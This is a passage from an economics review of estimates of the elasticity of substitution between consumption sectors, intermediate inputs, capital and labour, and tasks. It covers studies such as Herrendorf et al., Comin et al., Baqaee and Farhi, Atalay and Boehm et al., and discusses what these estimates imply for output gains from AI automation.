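People also change what they buy as they get richer. Suppose that over several decades the price of goods halves relative to services, and spending on services doubles relative to spending on goods. If income had no effect, σ would be zero. But if higher income alone would have raised the spending ratio by 80%, the price change explains only the remaining 11%, and σ is 0.85. The same data can therefore produce very different estimates, depending on how economists model the effect of income.

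Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, found that US consumers bought more services relative to food between 1947 and 2010, even though services became relatively more expensive. Under a plain CES utility function, in which income doesn't affect relative quantities, the quantity of services relative to food would have fallen. Income therefore seems to affect how consumers divide their spending between the two.

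To allow for the effect of income on spending, they added one constant to the quantity of food in the CES function and another to the quantity of services. The estimated constant for food is negative, as if people had to eat a minimum amount before any food counted. The constant for services is positive, as if households started with some services for free, which may partly represent cooking and childcare at home. With these constants, σ is no longer exactly the elasticity of substitution between the categories, although the two converge as people consume more.

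### Final purchases and value added

Herrendorf and colleagues estimated σ twice from US data for 1947 to 2010, dividing consumption into agriculture, manufacturing and services. For the first estimate, they used final purchases and assigned the whole price of each product to one sector, so a cotton shirt counted entirely as manufacturing. This estimate was 0.85, with a standard error of 0.06.

The next estimate used value added, which divides the price of each purchase among the industries that contributed to it. For a cotton shirt, growing the cotton counts as agriculture, making the shirt as manufacturing, and selling it as services. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.002, which is practically Leontief. The raw data also suggest a low value, because the quantity of manufacturing relative to services hardly changed in six decades even though their relative price changed substantially.

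The final-purchase estimate is less informative about a ceiling than its standard error suggests. When Herrendorf and colleagues set σ to exactly one, the model fitted the final purchases almost equally well, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the economy has a high ceiling or none.

Restaurant meals and groceries help explain why the two estimates differ. Both contain food from farms, so people can fairly easily replace one with the other. In the final-purchase data, a family that starts eating out moves its spending from agriculture to services. In the value-added data, the farm's part of the meal still counts as agriculture, so much less spending moves between sectors.

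Nearly everything people buy contains a lot of services. Shops and distributors account for about 45% of the price of supermarket food. Herrendorf and colleagues estimated that final products combine work from agriculture, manufacturing and services in almost fixed proportions. They put the weight of services at 0.62 in both food and manufactured goods, and at 0.90 in final services. A household that switched all its spending from services to manufactured goods would therefore still be buying mostly service-sector work.

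Income also matters less for value added than for final purchases. In the final-purchase data, rising income explains most of the shift towards services, even with relative prices held at their 1947 level. In the value-added data, neither income nor prices alone can explain the shift. This fits the restaurant example, since farms supply both groceries, which are a necessity, and restaurant meals, which are more of a luxury.

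The value-added estimate is usually the relevant one for automation, because machines take over work in particular industries. Fully automating a shirt factory makes shirts cheaper but doesn't change the cost of running the shop that sells them. The estimate based on final purchases is more relevant when a whole product becomes cheaper, including its delivery and sale, or when people switch from one product to another, such as from visiting an accountant to using a tax program.

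Combining the two measures can produce large errors. The 3.5-fold gain at σ = 0.85 combines an elasticity from final purchases with the one-fifth share of the economy used in the table above, which is a share of value added. With the value-added estimate of the elasticity, free goods would raise output by less than 0.1% if nobody changed sector, and by about 25% if workers and capital moved to services.

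The low estimate of σ from value-added data is less disputed than the model behind it. Alder, Boppart and Mueller, in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, note that studies disagree about whether stable preferences can explain the US record. Francisco Buera and Joseph Kaboski also found that a low σ best fits value-added data from 1870 onwards, but concluded that the standard model fails in recent decades. Herrendorf and colleagues attribute that failure to the assumption that all investment comes from manufacturing. By 2010 about half of investment came from services, so the assumption exaggerates the recent shift of consumption towards services.

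### Evidence from households and from 39 countries

Constants like those in the Herrendorf model matter less as people get richer, so the effect of income fades. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, instead used a function in which it can persist at any income. They call it non-homothetic CES. (Preferences are homothetic if richer people buy the same mix of things as poorer people when prices are the same.) For any two sectors i and j, it gives

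log(s_i/s_j) = (1−σ) log(p_i/p_j) + (1−σ)(ε_i − ε_j) log C + constant

C is real consumption. Each sector has its own ε, which is higher if demand for its products rises faster with income. The term with prices is the price effect, and the term with C is the income effect. Because σ and the ε's are separate parameters, σ can be high or low however strong the income effect is.

Standard statistics do not report C, but it follows from total spending E and the price and spending share of one reference sector. With manufacturing as the reference, ε_m is set to one and

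log C = log(E/p_m) + log(s_m)/(1−σ)

Substituting this into the equation for spending shares leaves only quantities that appear in ordinary data.

Comin and colleagues first applied the equation to about 61,000 observations from surveys of US urban households from 1999 to 2010. They divided spending into food at home, manufactured goods and services. High local demand can raise local prices, so they used prices in other regions to isolate price changes that local demand did not cause. They also used annual household income to reduce the effect of errors in reported quarterly spending.

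The estimates of σ ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. For the average household, a 1% increase in total spending raised the quantity of food by 0.37%, of manufactured goods by 0.83% and of services by 1.20%. The results were similar for households above and below the median income, which supports the assumption that income effects persist.

The international estimates use employment by sector in 39 countries since the Second World War, with an average of 42 years of data per country. The estimates of σ ranged from 0.25 to 0.63, depending on the sample and the controls for trade.

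| Study | Data | Measure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrendorf and colleagues | US, 1947–2010 | Final purchases | 0.85 |
| Herrendorf and colleagues | US, 1947–2010 | Value added | 0.002 |
| Comin and colleagues | US households, 1999–2010 | Final purchases | 0.20–0.33 |
| Comin and colleagues | US households, 1999–2010 | Value added | 0.3–0.5 |
| Comin and colleagues | 39 countries, postwar | Employment | 0.25–0.63 |
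| Comin and colleagues | 39 countries, postwar | Value added | 0.3–0.4 |

All the estimates are below one. In the household data, switching from final purchases to value added raises σ slightly, so final purchases do not always give the higher σ. The gap between 0.85 and 0.20–0.33 for final purchases must therefore have another source, probably a combination of how the two models treat income and the different periods and sources of price variation. A survey covering twelve years may also miss slower changes in what people buy.

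The international estimates depend on which sector serves as the reference, although in theory the choice should make no difference. In the full sample, σ is 0.57 with manufacturing as the reference and 0.33 with services or agriculture. In the economy where goods are a fifth of output, free goods would raise output by 34% if σ is 0.57 and by 12% if it is 0.33.

Comin and colleagues also calculated that, within countries, income effects explain at least 73% of the predicted change in employment in services relative to manufacturing, and 98% for agriculture relative to manufacturing. This does not mean that σ is close to one, because even if people are unwilling to substitute, prices can explain little of the change if they moved much less than incomes did.

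The non-homothetic function fits the changes within countries about twice as well as the older function with constants, but it explains only 29% of them. Much of the rest may come from factors outside the model, such as changing tastes or government policy.

### Narrower sectors

Estimates for three broad sectors cannot show whether people substitute between different services. Duernecker and colleagues divided US services into progressive industries, whose productivity grows faster than the services average, and stagnant ones, where it grows more slowly. They found that goods and services as a whole are complements, but progressive and stagnant services are substitutes.

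If so, services with slow productivity growth need not take over the economy. Duernecker and colleagues estimate that the shift towards slower sectors reduced US TFP growth from 0.81% to 0.57% a year between 1949 and 2019. They expect a smaller reduction in future, partly because few workers are left to move out of goods production. In their model, if productivity in stagnant services grows too slowly, people switch to progressive services so much that the stagnant services' share of spending shrinks to zero, even though stagnant services are luxuries.

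Sen (2024), in *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, uses US data on 43 industries to question how much rising income explains the shift towards services in consumption. Stagnant services account for most of the rise in the price of services relative to goods, while progressive services account for the rise in the relative quantity of services. Combining the two makes it look as if people bought more services despite higher prices because they were richer. Once Sen separates progressive services from the rest, the model accounts for the shift without any income effects.

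This contradicts the large role that Comin and colleagues give to income, but Sen explains US value added in consumption, while the 73% figure is for employment in 39 countries, including work that produces investment goods. More detailed categories do not always change the estimate of σ, which stayed about the same when Comin and colleagues separated housing from other services in the household data.

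Sen also found that goods and services are substitutes in investment. In *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2025) found that services have become cheaper relative to goods in investment, but more expensive in consumption and as inputs to other firms. A single σ for the whole economy may therefore understate how easily firms can expand their capital when one kind of investment becomes cheap.

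In *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change*, Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2025) attribute changes in consumption mainly to differences in productivity growth between sectors, which affect both prices and incomes. They forecast that consumption will continue to shift over the next two decades, but more slowly.

### Substitution inside broad categories

Products within a sector can be easy to substitute even when σ between sectors is low. Herrendorf and colleagues give the example of going to the cinema instead of a sports match. Both require a building and people who entertain, so switching between them barely changes the mix of goods and services. Ngai and Pissarides make the same point about typewriters and word processors, which are close substitutes. Labour would probably move towards whichever of the two improves faster, whereas between broad sectors it moves towards the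 one that improves more slowly.

This limits how well the estimates apply to AI. If students replace a human tutor with a chatbot, the change is entirely within services and has no direct effect on the σ between goods and services. AI also automates office work in both factories and banks, so automated and human work do not divide neatly by sector. The estimates are most useful for cases like automated manufacturing combined with human services, and less useful for cognitive work across the economy.

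Outsourcing can also change sector data without changing the work. If a car maker's security guards become employees of an outside firm, the value added by their work may move from manufacturing to services. Herrendorf and colleagues think outsourcing has little effect on their results, because official statistics classify each workplace separately and many in-house service units already count as services. Final purchases, which outsourcing does not affect, also show a clear shift towards services.

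### Quality, new products and larger price changes

If a medical treatment improves and statisticians miss it, the treatment's recorded price is too high and its recorded quantity too low. Herrendorf and colleagues tested how much such errors affect σ, using estimates from a 1996 report on US consumer prices by Michael Boskin and others. The report implies that official figures overstated annual price growth by 0.3 percentage points for food, 0.5 for manufactured goods and 0.6 for services because they missed quality improvements and new products. Correcting for this raised the estimate of σ for final purchases only from 0.85 to 0.90.

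The correction is small partly because the errors are similar across sectors, and only differences between the errors affect relative prices. The report gives no such figures for value added, where the near-zero estimate depends on relative quantities being nearly constant. If services had improved relative to goods by one percentage point a year more than the data show, their true relative quantity in 2010 would have been almost 90% higher than recorded, making a σ near zero much harder to defend.

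Automation could change relative prices much more than they changed over the decades behind these estimates. In Comin and colleagues' calibration to the postwar United States, productivity grows fastest in agriculture, at 2.9% a year, and slowest in services, at 1.1%. Over 60 years, that gap makes farm products about 65% cheaper relative to services. Automation could reduce the cost of some work by 90% or more in far less time, so applying even a precise estimate from this period to automation would require a large extrapolation.

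## Estimates from intermediate inputs and supply chains

Firms spend about half of their revenue on intermediate inputs, such as steel, electricity and software, which they buy from other firms. If firms cannot easily replace one input with another, slow progress in one industry holds back all the industries that buy from it. Economists have used industry accounts and the aftermath of natural disasters to estimate how easily firms can switch inputs, and many of these estimates are close to zero.

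### Hulten's theorem

Suppose one industry becomes slightly more productive, so that it makes more from the same inputs. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy the effect on total output depends only on the industry's sales relative to GDP:

d log Y / d log A_i = λ_i

Here Y is total output, A_i is the industry's productivity and λ_i is its sales divided by GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4% of GDP, a 1% gain in its productivity raises total output by 0.04%. The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect this result because workers and inputs in an efficient economy are already where they add most, so moving a few of them after a tiny change gains almost nothing.

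Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show why the theorem can mislead when changes are large. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem treats them as equally important. But losing most of the country's electricity would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart. After the first small change, λ_i itself starts to move, and this determines how the effect on output bends:

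d² log Y / d(log A_i)² = dλ_i / d log A_i

When inputs are complements, λ_i rises as the industry becomes less productive, because buyers pay a much higher price for a slightly smaller quantity. Each further productivity loss therefore reduces aggregate output by more than the last. λ_i falls as the industry becomes more productive, so each further gain raises aggregate output by less.

The table applies their formulas to an industry with sales of 4% of GDP, in an economy where industries use only labour.

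| σ | Productivity halves, workers stay | Productivity halves, workers move | Productivity doubles, workers stay | Productivity doubles, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | −3.8% | 0% | +2.0% |
| 0.1 | −29% | −3.7% | +0.5% | +2.1% |
| 0.5 | −3.8% | −3.2% | +2.0% | +2.4% |
| 1 | −2.7% | −2.7% | +2.8% | +2.8% |

At σ = 1 the effect in logarithms is exactly what Hulten's theorem predicts. At σ = 0 the loss is enormous if workers cannot change industries, but only 3.8% if they can, because the struggling industry then expands from 4% of the workforce to 7.7%. A very low elasticity therefore causes an enormous loss only if something also prevents workers from moving to the weak link.

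The asymmetry reverses between firms in the same industry because their products are usually substitutes. If one supermarket chain closes, its customers can shop at another, so losing Walmart would matter less than one would expect from its sales.

### The oil shocks and a model of 88 industries

Baqaee and Farhi use the 1970s oil shocks to show how large the amplification can be. They estimate that between 1973 and 1980 world oil production fell 13% below trend. Oil sales were 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output. But by 1979 oil's share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, raises the estimated loss to 0.61%.

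These figures also imply a very low elasticity. Spending on oil relative to everything else rose about 4.5-fold while its quantity fell by 13%, which gives a σ of about 0.08 under the CES formula. If anything besides the shortfall helped raise the price, the true elasticity was higher. By 1986 oil's share of world GDP had returned to its pre-crisis level.

For a model of 88 US industries, Baqaee and Farhi chose three elasticities, based mostly on earlier estimates:

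- 0.9 between the products that consumers buy from different industries
- 0.5 between an industry's primary factors (its own labour and capital) and its purchased inputs
- 0.001 among the purchased inputs

In this model, a large fall in productivity does much more damage in oil and gas than in retail trade, although the two have similar sales. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas, so consumers cannot avoid the shortage by buying different products. The oil and gas industry also relies little on purchased inputs, so extra supplies from other industries cannot raise its output much.

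Because losses outweigh gains, ordinary fluctuations in industries' productivity reduce average output. Over four-year periods, when workers cannot change industries, the reduction is 1.3% larger than under Cobb-Douglas. With somewhat higher elasticities (0.6 instead of 0.5, and 0.2 instead of 0.001), it is about 0.7% larger.

To check the three elasticities, Baqaee and Farhi compared how much industries' sales shares fluctuate in the model and in US data. The model matches the data well if workers stay in their industries, but its sales shares fluctuate too little if workers move freely between industries. This supports low elasticities over a few years, but the comparison assumes that sales shares change only because of productivity, and changes in what customers want would also affect them.

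### How purchased inputs multiply productivity differences

Hulten's theorem weights each industry's productivity gain by the industry's total sales as a share of GDP. Total sales include sales to other firms, so the shares add up to more than 100%. If intermediate inputs take up half of revenue, the shares add up to 200%, and a 1% productivity gain in every industry raises output by 2%. Better steelmaking, for example, makes trucks cheaper, which reduces the cost of delivering ore to steelmakers.

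In the working paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, which led to a 2011 article, Charles Jones uses this multiplier to explain income gaps between countries. Capital has a similar effect, since a more productive country can afford more machines. With this effect alone, doubling productivity in every industry multiplies income by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, if capital receives a third of income. Adding the multiplier from purchased inputs raises that to 2^3, or 8.

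Jones then adds complementary inputs, so that one bad input reduces output a lot. Suppose production combines ten inputs in fixed proportions, and a country is half as productive as others at making one of them. Its output is 50% lower if workers cannot move between inputs, but only 9% lower if they can. Baqaee and Farhi credit Jones with noticing that how much a weak link reduces output depends on whether the market allocates workers. Workers have decades to move, so the smaller loss is more relevant to lasting income gaps, unless something such as regulation or poor transport keeps them where they are.

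Jones's model can easily produce the more than 50-fold income gap between the richest and poorest countries, but this does not show that weak links cause the gap. With the eightfold effect above, a 3.7-fold difference in productivity would be enough to produce it without any complementarity. Consumers in the model also substitute easily between final products, which works against weak links by making GDP depend disproportionately on the things a country makes best.

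Complementarity makes the multiplier asymmetric, as another example adapted from Baqaee and Farhi shows. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of a single good and uses up 50 of them as inputs, leaving 50 to consume. Production uses labour and inputs in fixed proportions. If productivity doubles, the same labour and inputs produce 200 units, and consumption triples to 150. If productivity halves, they produce 50 units, all of which the economy needs as inputs, so nothing remains to consume. Under Cobb-Douglas, consumption would quadruple in the first case and fall to a quarter in the second.

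### How firms' purchases respond to prices

These calculations assume values for the elasticities. *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay, 2017) estimates them from the annual purchases of 30 US industries between 1997 and 2013. The method uses the same relationship as the consumer studies. If the price of lumber rises by 1% relative to the prices of a furniture maker's other inputs, lumber's share of input spending changes by (1−σ)%. In Atalay's four example industries, the share of the most important input rose by an average of 0.85% for each 1% rise in its relative price, which implies a σ of 0.15.

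This comparison could be wrong, because changes in technology can affect both prices and purchases. Atalay therefore used changes in US military spending, which affect demand for ships, aircraft and tanks, and for the materials that go into them. The resulting estimate of σ among inputs from different industries is about −0.1. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the 90% confidence interval extends up to about 0.2, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive. Atalay uses 0.1 in the rest of the paper.

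Atalay estimated a higher elasticity, 0.8 to 0.9, between purchased inputs and an industry's own labour and capital, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of one. Estimates from data on individual manufacturing plants were 0.4 to 0.8.

Low elasticities also change how economists interpret recessions. When inputs are complements, a shock to one industry spreads to others and looks like a shock to the whole economy. Atalay attributes 83% of the variation in US output growth to shocks in individual industries when using the estimated elasticities, compared with 21% when all the elasticities are set to one.

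The low elasticity among inputs reflects adjustment within a year, when contracts and equipment may leave firms little choice. The elasticity was somewhat larger when Atalay measured changes over two years. Because the data group products into only 30 industries, they also don't show any switching between products of the same industry, such as from one kind of plastic to another.

### When disasters cut off inputs

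The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 reduced Japanese manufacturing output by about 15 percentage points within a month, and output did not return to trend until July. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied the effect on American factories that depended on Japanese parts. They used customs records to compare the US subsidiaries of Japanese companies with other multinational firms. Inputs from Japan made up 22% of the subsidiaries' costs, compared with 1% at non-multinational firms.

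Monthly production figures were not available for most firms, so Boehm and colleagues used exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy. By this measure, the subsidiaries' output in May was 53% below its usual level, roughly matching the fall in their imports of inputs. Separate production data for car plants show a similar fall of 59%.

Imported inputs from all countries made up 35% of the subsidiaries' costs. If σ had been one and firms had kept their other inputs unchanged, halving imports would have reduced output by only about 22%. A fall in output proportional to the fall in imports suggests that firms needed the inputs in nearly fixed proportions. Output would also have fallen proportionally at any σ if firms had halved their other inputs too, but Boehm and colleagues found no significant reduction in the subsidiaries' US workforce.

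They then estimated elasticities by comparing each firm's inputs and output in the six months before and after the earthquake.

| Study | Firms or industries | Inputs compared | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atalay | 30 US industries | Inputs from different industries | −0.1 (0.1 used in the model) |
| Atalay | 30 US industries | Purchased inputs and own labour and capital | 0.8–0.9 |
| Boehm and colleagues | 105 US subsidiaries of Japanese firms | Japanese and other materials | 0.2 |
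| Boehm and colleagues | 105 US subsidiaries of Japanese firms | Materials and own labour and capital | 0.03 |
| Boehm and colleagues | 445 other US firms | Japanese and other materials | 0.4–0.6 |
| Boehm and colleagues | 445 other US firms | Materials and own labour and capital | 0.03–0.04 |

The subsidiaries bought 86% of their imported inputs from within their own corporate group, and such parts are probably specialised and hard to replace. The other firms bought more from outsiders and could switch more easily. Some estimates are very uncertain. For the subsidiaries, the 95% confidence interval for the elasticity of substitution among materials is 0.02 to 0.43. The interval for the elasticity between materials on one side and labour and capital on the other reaches 0.67. The version Boehm and colleagues published in 2019 also reports strong complementarity.

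In a 2021 paper, Vasco Carvalho and co-authors traced the effects of the same earthquake through supply chains inside Japan. Boehm and colleagues cite an early version, in which Carvalho's team found large effects on both the suppliers and the customers of the firms the earthquake hit.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, found effects similar to the earthquake's after major US natural disasters between 1978 and 2013. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat used these reports to identify firms whose suppliers were headquartered in a county hit by a disaster.

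The suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest effect about a year after the disaster. These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of the customers' costs. If σ were one, a supplier that lost 4% of its output would reduce its customer's output by about 2.5% × 4%, or 0.1%. With fixed proportions, no stocks and no other supplier, the customer would lose the full 4%. The measured effect is much closer to the fixed-proportions case. In total, customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar that suppliers lost.

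The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, even when they were far from the disaster. This is direct evidence of complementarity, since a customer that could substitute would have bought more from them.

However, customers' sales fell significantly only when the affected supplier made specialized inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialization by whether the supplier's industry makes differentiated goods, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it has. In *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks*, Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022) extended the period to 2017 and found that firms with many suppliers, or suppliers in many places, suffered less. A single near-zero σ therefore doesn't describe all inputs well, even in the short run.

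### From sudden shortages to gradual automation

If σ between tasks were as low as Atalay's 0.1, automation would raise output little until it was nearly complete. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinite cognitive output would add less than 5% to GDP at σ = 0.1, compared with 50% at σ = 0.5. There are good reasons not to apply the 0.1 estimate to automation over a decade or more.

Disasters show what firms do without an input they need, but automation makes inputs cheaper and more plentiful. A car maker that runs out of one kind of chip cannot finish its cars, but this does not tell us what it would do if chips cost a tenth as much. It might add features or redesign the car to use more chips. The CES formula assumes the same elasticity in both directions, but disasters provide evidence only about shortages. Atalay's data include price falls as well as rises, so they are more relevant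 to gains from automation, although most of the price changes are only a few percent a year.

Firms also have far more time to adjust to automation. Boehm and colleagues caution that their estimates apply to short disruptions, during which firms cannot change their supply chains. Over several years, firms can find new suppliers and change their products, and workers can change industries, which raises output even at σ = 0. Long-run estimates of substitution between inputs are therefore a better guide to automation, and the near-zero figures are best read as a lower bound.

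The short-run estimates matter more if automation is fast. Boehm and colleagues point out that even after a permanent change, low elasticities apply while firms reorganise their supply chains. If AI made some inputs much cheaper within months, output could rise only slightly at first, and most of the gain would come later.

Inputs also differ from tasks. When a firm buys legal advice, it pays for research, drafting and negotiation together, and AI may do only some of these. Estimates from supply chains, like those for consumer sectors, are therefore most relevant when automation advances much faster in some industries than in others.

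Decades of uneven productivity growth across industries give some evidence of how much complementarity dampens gradual gains. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014. If each industry had kept its 1948 sales relative to GDP, the same improvements would have raised it by 87%. The shift of spending towards slowly improving industries therefore reduced growth by about a fifth. Part of that shift occurred because people became richer, so complementarity alone reduced growth by less than a fifth. The reduction would be larger if automation widened the productivity gaps between industries beyond those of the postwar decades.

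## Estimates from capital, labour and computers

Economists rarely estimate σ between tasks directly. They would need the price and quantity of each task, but firms' accounts record spending on workers, machines and materials, not on tasks such as checking invoices or training new staff. Matthew Barnett's estimate from remote work is one exception. Most evidence is indirect and comes from how firms substitute between capital and labour or from how much income computers earn.

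### Why the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is an upper bound on σ because it also includes tasks that switch from people to machines. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, if w is the wage and r is the rent on a unit of capital, firms that minimise costs choose

K/L = (w/r)^σ × M/H

K is total capital, L is total labour, and ψ_k and ψ_ℓ are the productivity of capital and labour at each task. M is the sum of ψ_k^(σ−1) over the tasks machines do, and H is the sum of ψ_ℓ^(σ−1) over the tasks people do.

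If no task switches between workers and machines when wages rise relative to the cost of capital, M and H stay the same. Each 1% rise in w/r then raises K/L by σ%, so the capital–labour elasticity equals σ.

If some tasks switch to machines, M rises and H falls, so K/L rises by more than σ%. Higher wages never move a task back to people, so in this model the capital–labour elasticity is at least σ.

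The measured elasticity can be much higher than σ. Suppose machines do 50 out of 100 tasks of equal size, σ is 0.3, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. If no task moves between workers and machines, K/L rises by 2.9%. If one task moves to machines, K/L rises by 7.1%, and the measured elasticity is 0.72. The argument therefore sets an upper limit on σ but no lower limit.

### Estimates of the capital–labour elasticity

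The capital–labour elasticity is hard to measure because new technology can change both wages and the use of machines. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) cites a 1978 proof that data on output, inputs and their marginal products over time cannot identify the elasticity without further assumptions. Researchers have to assume something about how technology changes or find price differences that technology did not cause.

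The largest review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. But less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers were more likely to report positive, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5.

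Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to methods they consider better, which lowered the estimate to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. Two preferences are enough to produce the 0.3: comparing industries instead of countries, and using firms' demand for capital as well as for labour. For a reader who rejects those preferences, a figure closer to 0.5 is more appropriate.

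Oberfield and Raval used differences in local wages between US manufacturing plants. To isolate wage differences that local technology did not cause, they used factors such as climate, which affects where people want to live. They found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant. For manufacturing as a whole it was 0.5 to 0.7, because plants that use a lot of capital gain customers when wages rise. In the simplest version of their model, the two figures are related by

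σ_total = (1−χ) × σ_plant + χ × ε

Here ε is the elasticity of demand for a plant's products, and χ measures how much capital's share of costs varies between plants, from 0 if the share is the same at every plant to 1 if each plant uses only capital or only labour. The lower figure limits σ between tasks within a plant. The higher figure also includes the effect of customers switching between plants.

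Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, used statistical methods for variables that move together over time. Jones and Tonetti report that Young's estimate of the capital–labour elasticity, based on US industry data, is 0.4 to 0.5.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates elasticities of substitution from changes in prices and cost shares in nine industries across twelve countries. The estimate is 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and all other inputs, but it is 0.82 when computers and communications equipment are grouped with software. Such a large difference between overlapping categories suggests that the estimates for digital capital are not very reliable.

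Some economists have found much higher values. Oberfield and Raval list an estimate of 1.25 by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, based on differences between countries, and a range of 1.3 to 1.6 by Thomas Piketty. Even if these estimates were right, σ between tasks could still be well below one, since the capital–labour elasticity is only an upper bound on it.

### Where the upper bound could fail

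The argument assumes that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Bontadini and colleagues point out that if they are not, the capital–labour elasticity combines substitution within tasks and between tasks, and only task-level data can separate the two.

Oberfield and Raval's formula, applied to tasks instead of plants, shows that the capital–labour elasticity can be lower than σ, the elasticity between tasks. Suppose the elasticity within tasks is 0.2, σ is 0.6 and χ is 0.5. The capital–labour elasticity is then 0.4. It is therefore an upper bound on σ only if people and machines replace each other within a task at least as easily as one task replaces another.

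This is more plausible when tasks are defined more narrowly, but then more of the difficulty of replacing people counts as a low σ between tasks. The bound is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks, while forecasts often concern broad categories such as cognitive work.

Errors in the data can also make the bound too low. When a firm rents computing from a cloud provider, national accounts usually record the spending as a purchased service instead of as capital. Bontadini and colleagues show that this biases estimated elasticities downwards in industries that use the cloud.

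σ may not lie far below the bound. Young finds that the productivity of capital and that of labour tend to move in opposite directions, and suggests that reallocating tasks may explain this. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when machines take over a task, capital spreads over more tasks and labour concentrates on fewer, which makes capital look less productive and labour more productive. An estimate that attributes these changes to productivity leaves out some of the switching between people and machines, so it should be closer to σ. In that case σ could be around 0.4 or 0.5.

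### The income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of US private business-sector income that goes to owners of information technology. This share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, cheaper computing should have raised the share.

The fall is good evidence that σ is below one, but weak evidence of how far below. Suppose the price of computing fell by 90% relative to other inputs after 2000. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, a fall in their income share from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of 0.84. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have dropped to 0.9%.

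However, computers also took over new tasks. Each new task raises their share of income, which partly offsets the effect of falling prices. A σ of 0.3 fits the figures if computers now do about three and a half times as many tasks as they did in 2000, so 0.84 is another upper bound on σ in this example. New tasks can also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s, when firms were putting computers to many new uses. But because the model can account for both a rise and a fall in the share, the share is a weak test of the model unless we also know how many tasks computers do.

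Cloud computing probably does not explain the fall. If a bank rents servers instead of buying them, the income from those servers moves from the bank to the cloud provider but stays in the national total. However, Bontadini and colleagues note that if cloud providers earn unusually high profits because of market power, capital's share of income looks too high, which would hide part of a fall.

The definition of a computer matters more. Jones and Tonetti use a series on information-processing equipment. Bontadini and colleagues looked separately at software, including research and development on software and AI, and found that its share of US business income has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise was in the industries that produce software. In other industries the share rose only modestly, although the increase is larger if cloud payments count as capital income.

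More recent data might change these estimates further, because Jones and Tonetti's data date from December 2024 and do not cover the AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate that the US stock of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27% a year between 2013 and 2024.

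If the income share of computers rises again, it could mean either that σ is above one for AI or that AI is taking over tasks faster than falling prices reduce spending on each task. Such a rise can reverse within a few years, as the one during the dot-com boom did.

### Estimates for AI, robots and occupations

Luduvice and Pinheiro also estimated how easily AI capital replaces a combination of other equipment and highly skilled workers. They found an elasticity of about 0.89, which makes the two only slightly complementary. This figure includes AI taking over tasks from skilled workers, so σ between tasks could be lower. It is also an early estimate, and AI has a weight of only about 2.4% in their production function.

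*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) comes closer to measuring σ itself. It uses Danish records that link workers, firms and robots to estimate a model of how firms reorganise production when they adopt robots, and the model includes the elasticity of substitution between production tasks. Firms that adopted robots expanded, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. According to Heckman's (2023) lecture slides on the paper, their sales rose by about 20% on average and their total wages by about 8%, so total wages fell by about a tenth relative to sales. Robots taking over tasks and substitution between tasks could both contribute to that fall, so an estimate of σ from such data depends on how the model separates them.

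Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, measures how easily robots replace workers within an occupation. When robots became 10% cheaper to use, wages in US production and transportation jobs fell by 1.2%. In production jobs, robots replaced workers more easily than other capital goods did. This supports the assumption that machines can be close substitutes for people within a task, but it does not show whether one task can replace another.

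Studies of occupations can produce elasticities far above one. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) reports an average of 3.12 across 306 US occupations. This measures how readily workers change jobs. When an occupation's pay rises by 1% relative to others, its relative employment rises by about 3%. The estimate does not measure how well one occupation's work can replace another's. A clinic needs both nurses and receptionists, even though a nurse may be able to retrain as a receptionist.

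The production side of Fan's model has a separate σ. Every task belongs to exactly one occupation, so if no tasks move between people and machines, the elasticity of demand between occupations equals σ, the elasticity between tasks. The 3.12 figure is therefore compatible with any value of σ.

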